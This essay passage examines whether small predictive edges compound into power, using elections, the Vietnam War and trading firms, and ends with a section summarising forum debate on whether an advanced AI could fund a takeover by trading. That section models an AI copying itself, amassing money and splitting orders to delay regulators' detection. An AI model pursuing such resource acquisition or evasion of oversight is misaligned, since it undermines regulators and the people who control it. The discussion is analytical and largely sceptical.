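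### Politics and war

Elections happen too rarely for a small edge to show. Suppose an adviser raises a party's chance of winning each American presidential election from 50 to 55 per cent, which would be a large edge in trading. Ten elections take forty years, and the party would have about a 50 per cent chance of winning more than half of them, compared with 38 per cent without the adviser. Other parties would notice and copy the party's methods long before then.

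A campaign makes thousands of smaller decisions, and it can test fundraising emails much as Bing tests headlines. But all this work counts towards one result on one day, and a recession or scandal can hurt every candidate of a party at once. A winning party can reinvest some of its gains by using office to attract donors or change the rules. This is probably the most dangerous form of compounding in politics, and constitutions limit it with fixed terms, courts and further elections.

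The Vietnam War is a well-documented case in which many small victories did not decide the outcome. American commanders pursued a strategy of attrition, trying to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them, and measured progress by body counts. In 1995 the Vietnamese government estimated that 1.1 million communist fighters had died. The United States lost about 58,000 people, and its South Vietnamese ally lost more than 200,000 soldiers. Despite its side's heavier losses, North Vietnam won the war in 1975.

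One reason is that the side that lost most of the battles could choose how often to fight. Pentagon analysts found in 1967 that communist forces had started most of the firefights they studied, so those forces could keep their losses bearable by fighting less. Similarly, a bettor with an edge cannot ruin an opponent who sets the stakes. The American side also could not use its victories to build strength for later battles, because each one used up lives, money and public support, and public support ran out first.

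The body count was also a poor guide to winning, and officers had reason to exaggerate it. An adviser that maximised it would have made the same mistake as a search engine that maximises clicks. In 1975 the American colonel Harry Summers told a North Vietnamese colonel that North Vietnam had never beaten the Americans on the battlefield, and his counterpart replied that this might be so but was irrelevant.

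One war cannot prove that tactical edges never accumulate. They should accumulate when the weaker side can neither avoid battle nor replace its losses, and when the winner gains resources by winning. But an adviser would seldom know in advance whether a war met these conditions, and a government could not repeat the war to find out.

### Turning trading profits into power

A firm that dominates trading might try to buy influence elsewhere, but its profits are small compared with the largest budgets. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International. That is about five times Jane Street's record trading revenue for 2025, and nearly twice what Medallion made from trading in 31 years. Jane Street's revenue would pay for about two days of US federal spending, which is roughly $7 trillion a year.

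Political influence costs much less than running a government. In *Wall Street Mysteries*, the economist Kling notes that Robert Mercer of Renaissance was significantly involved in Donald Trump's campaign, while James Simons and other executives at the firm gave heavily to Democrats. They had grown rich from the same edge and spent part of the money on opposing sides. A single owner of a powerful adviser would avoid this split but would still face opponents with money of their own.

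A trading firm can also use its money to buy stakes in companies that may become more powerful than any trading firm, as Jane Street did with Anthropic. Such a stake could be worth more than many years of trading profits. But choosing it well requires judgement about the next decade, and an edge in predicting the next minute helps little with that. The owner also depends on the state to protect its property, and Paul Christiano pointed out that the state could confiscate it instead.

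### Could an AI fund a takeover by trading?

People on internet forums about AI have debated whether an advanced system could fund a takeover by trading in financial markets. One participant suggested that a system that combined many sources of information and anticipated other traders might make 2 per cent a day. At that rate, $1 million would become about $147 million after a year of 252 trading days, and $3.2 trillion after three years.

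Sceptics replied that the market would run out of mispriced securities. If the system works out that a drug trial has succeeded and a $10 share will soon be worth $20, it can buy only the limited number of shares for sale between those prices.

The other side answered that the system could keep finding new opportunities. A hedge fund cannot easily double its staff of analysts, but an AI system can run more copies of itself and have each study a different company. It might also find patterns in data that no fund now uses, and rivals would struggle to copy its methods. On this view, profits would disappear only once the system had corrected prices across the whole market, and by then it might account for most of the trading.

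The sceptics thought that extra intelligence would bring diminishing returns, because most price movements are random or follow patterns that nobody can find. Another participant thought a good enough predictor could make enormous sums on short-term trades, but expected others to respond to their losses by trading only for the long term. The predictor could still earn the bid-ask spread on the remaining trades.

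In the earlier example, a trader with a skill of 0.05 made about $42 million a year from 200 large stocks. Under the capacity formula, a trader with an extraordinary skill of 0.5 would earn roughly a thousand times as much, about $42 billion a year before costs. That is close to what Jane Street made in 2025. Ten times as many equally large markets would bring in $420 billion, about twice Alphabet's planned spending on infrastructure, but few markets are that large.

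Earning this much would also be very hard to hide, because the system would have to trade a quarter of each stock's daily volume. India's regulator objected to Jane Street purchases that made up no more than a quarter of trading in most of the shares involved. Splitting the orders among many accounts might delay detection but would not reduce their total effect on prices.

The sceptics therefore seem right that trading alone could not pay for a takeover, though it could make the system's owner extremely rich. It would be more worrying if the owner spent the profits on improving the AI, since better training methods don't run out the way mispriced shares do. One forum participant argued that a trading firm with the lead in AI might find further research profitable at every step, right up to a catastrophe. To gain that lead, however, the firm would have to overtake AI developers that can spend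 several times its revenue. Another participant doubted that a trading system would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
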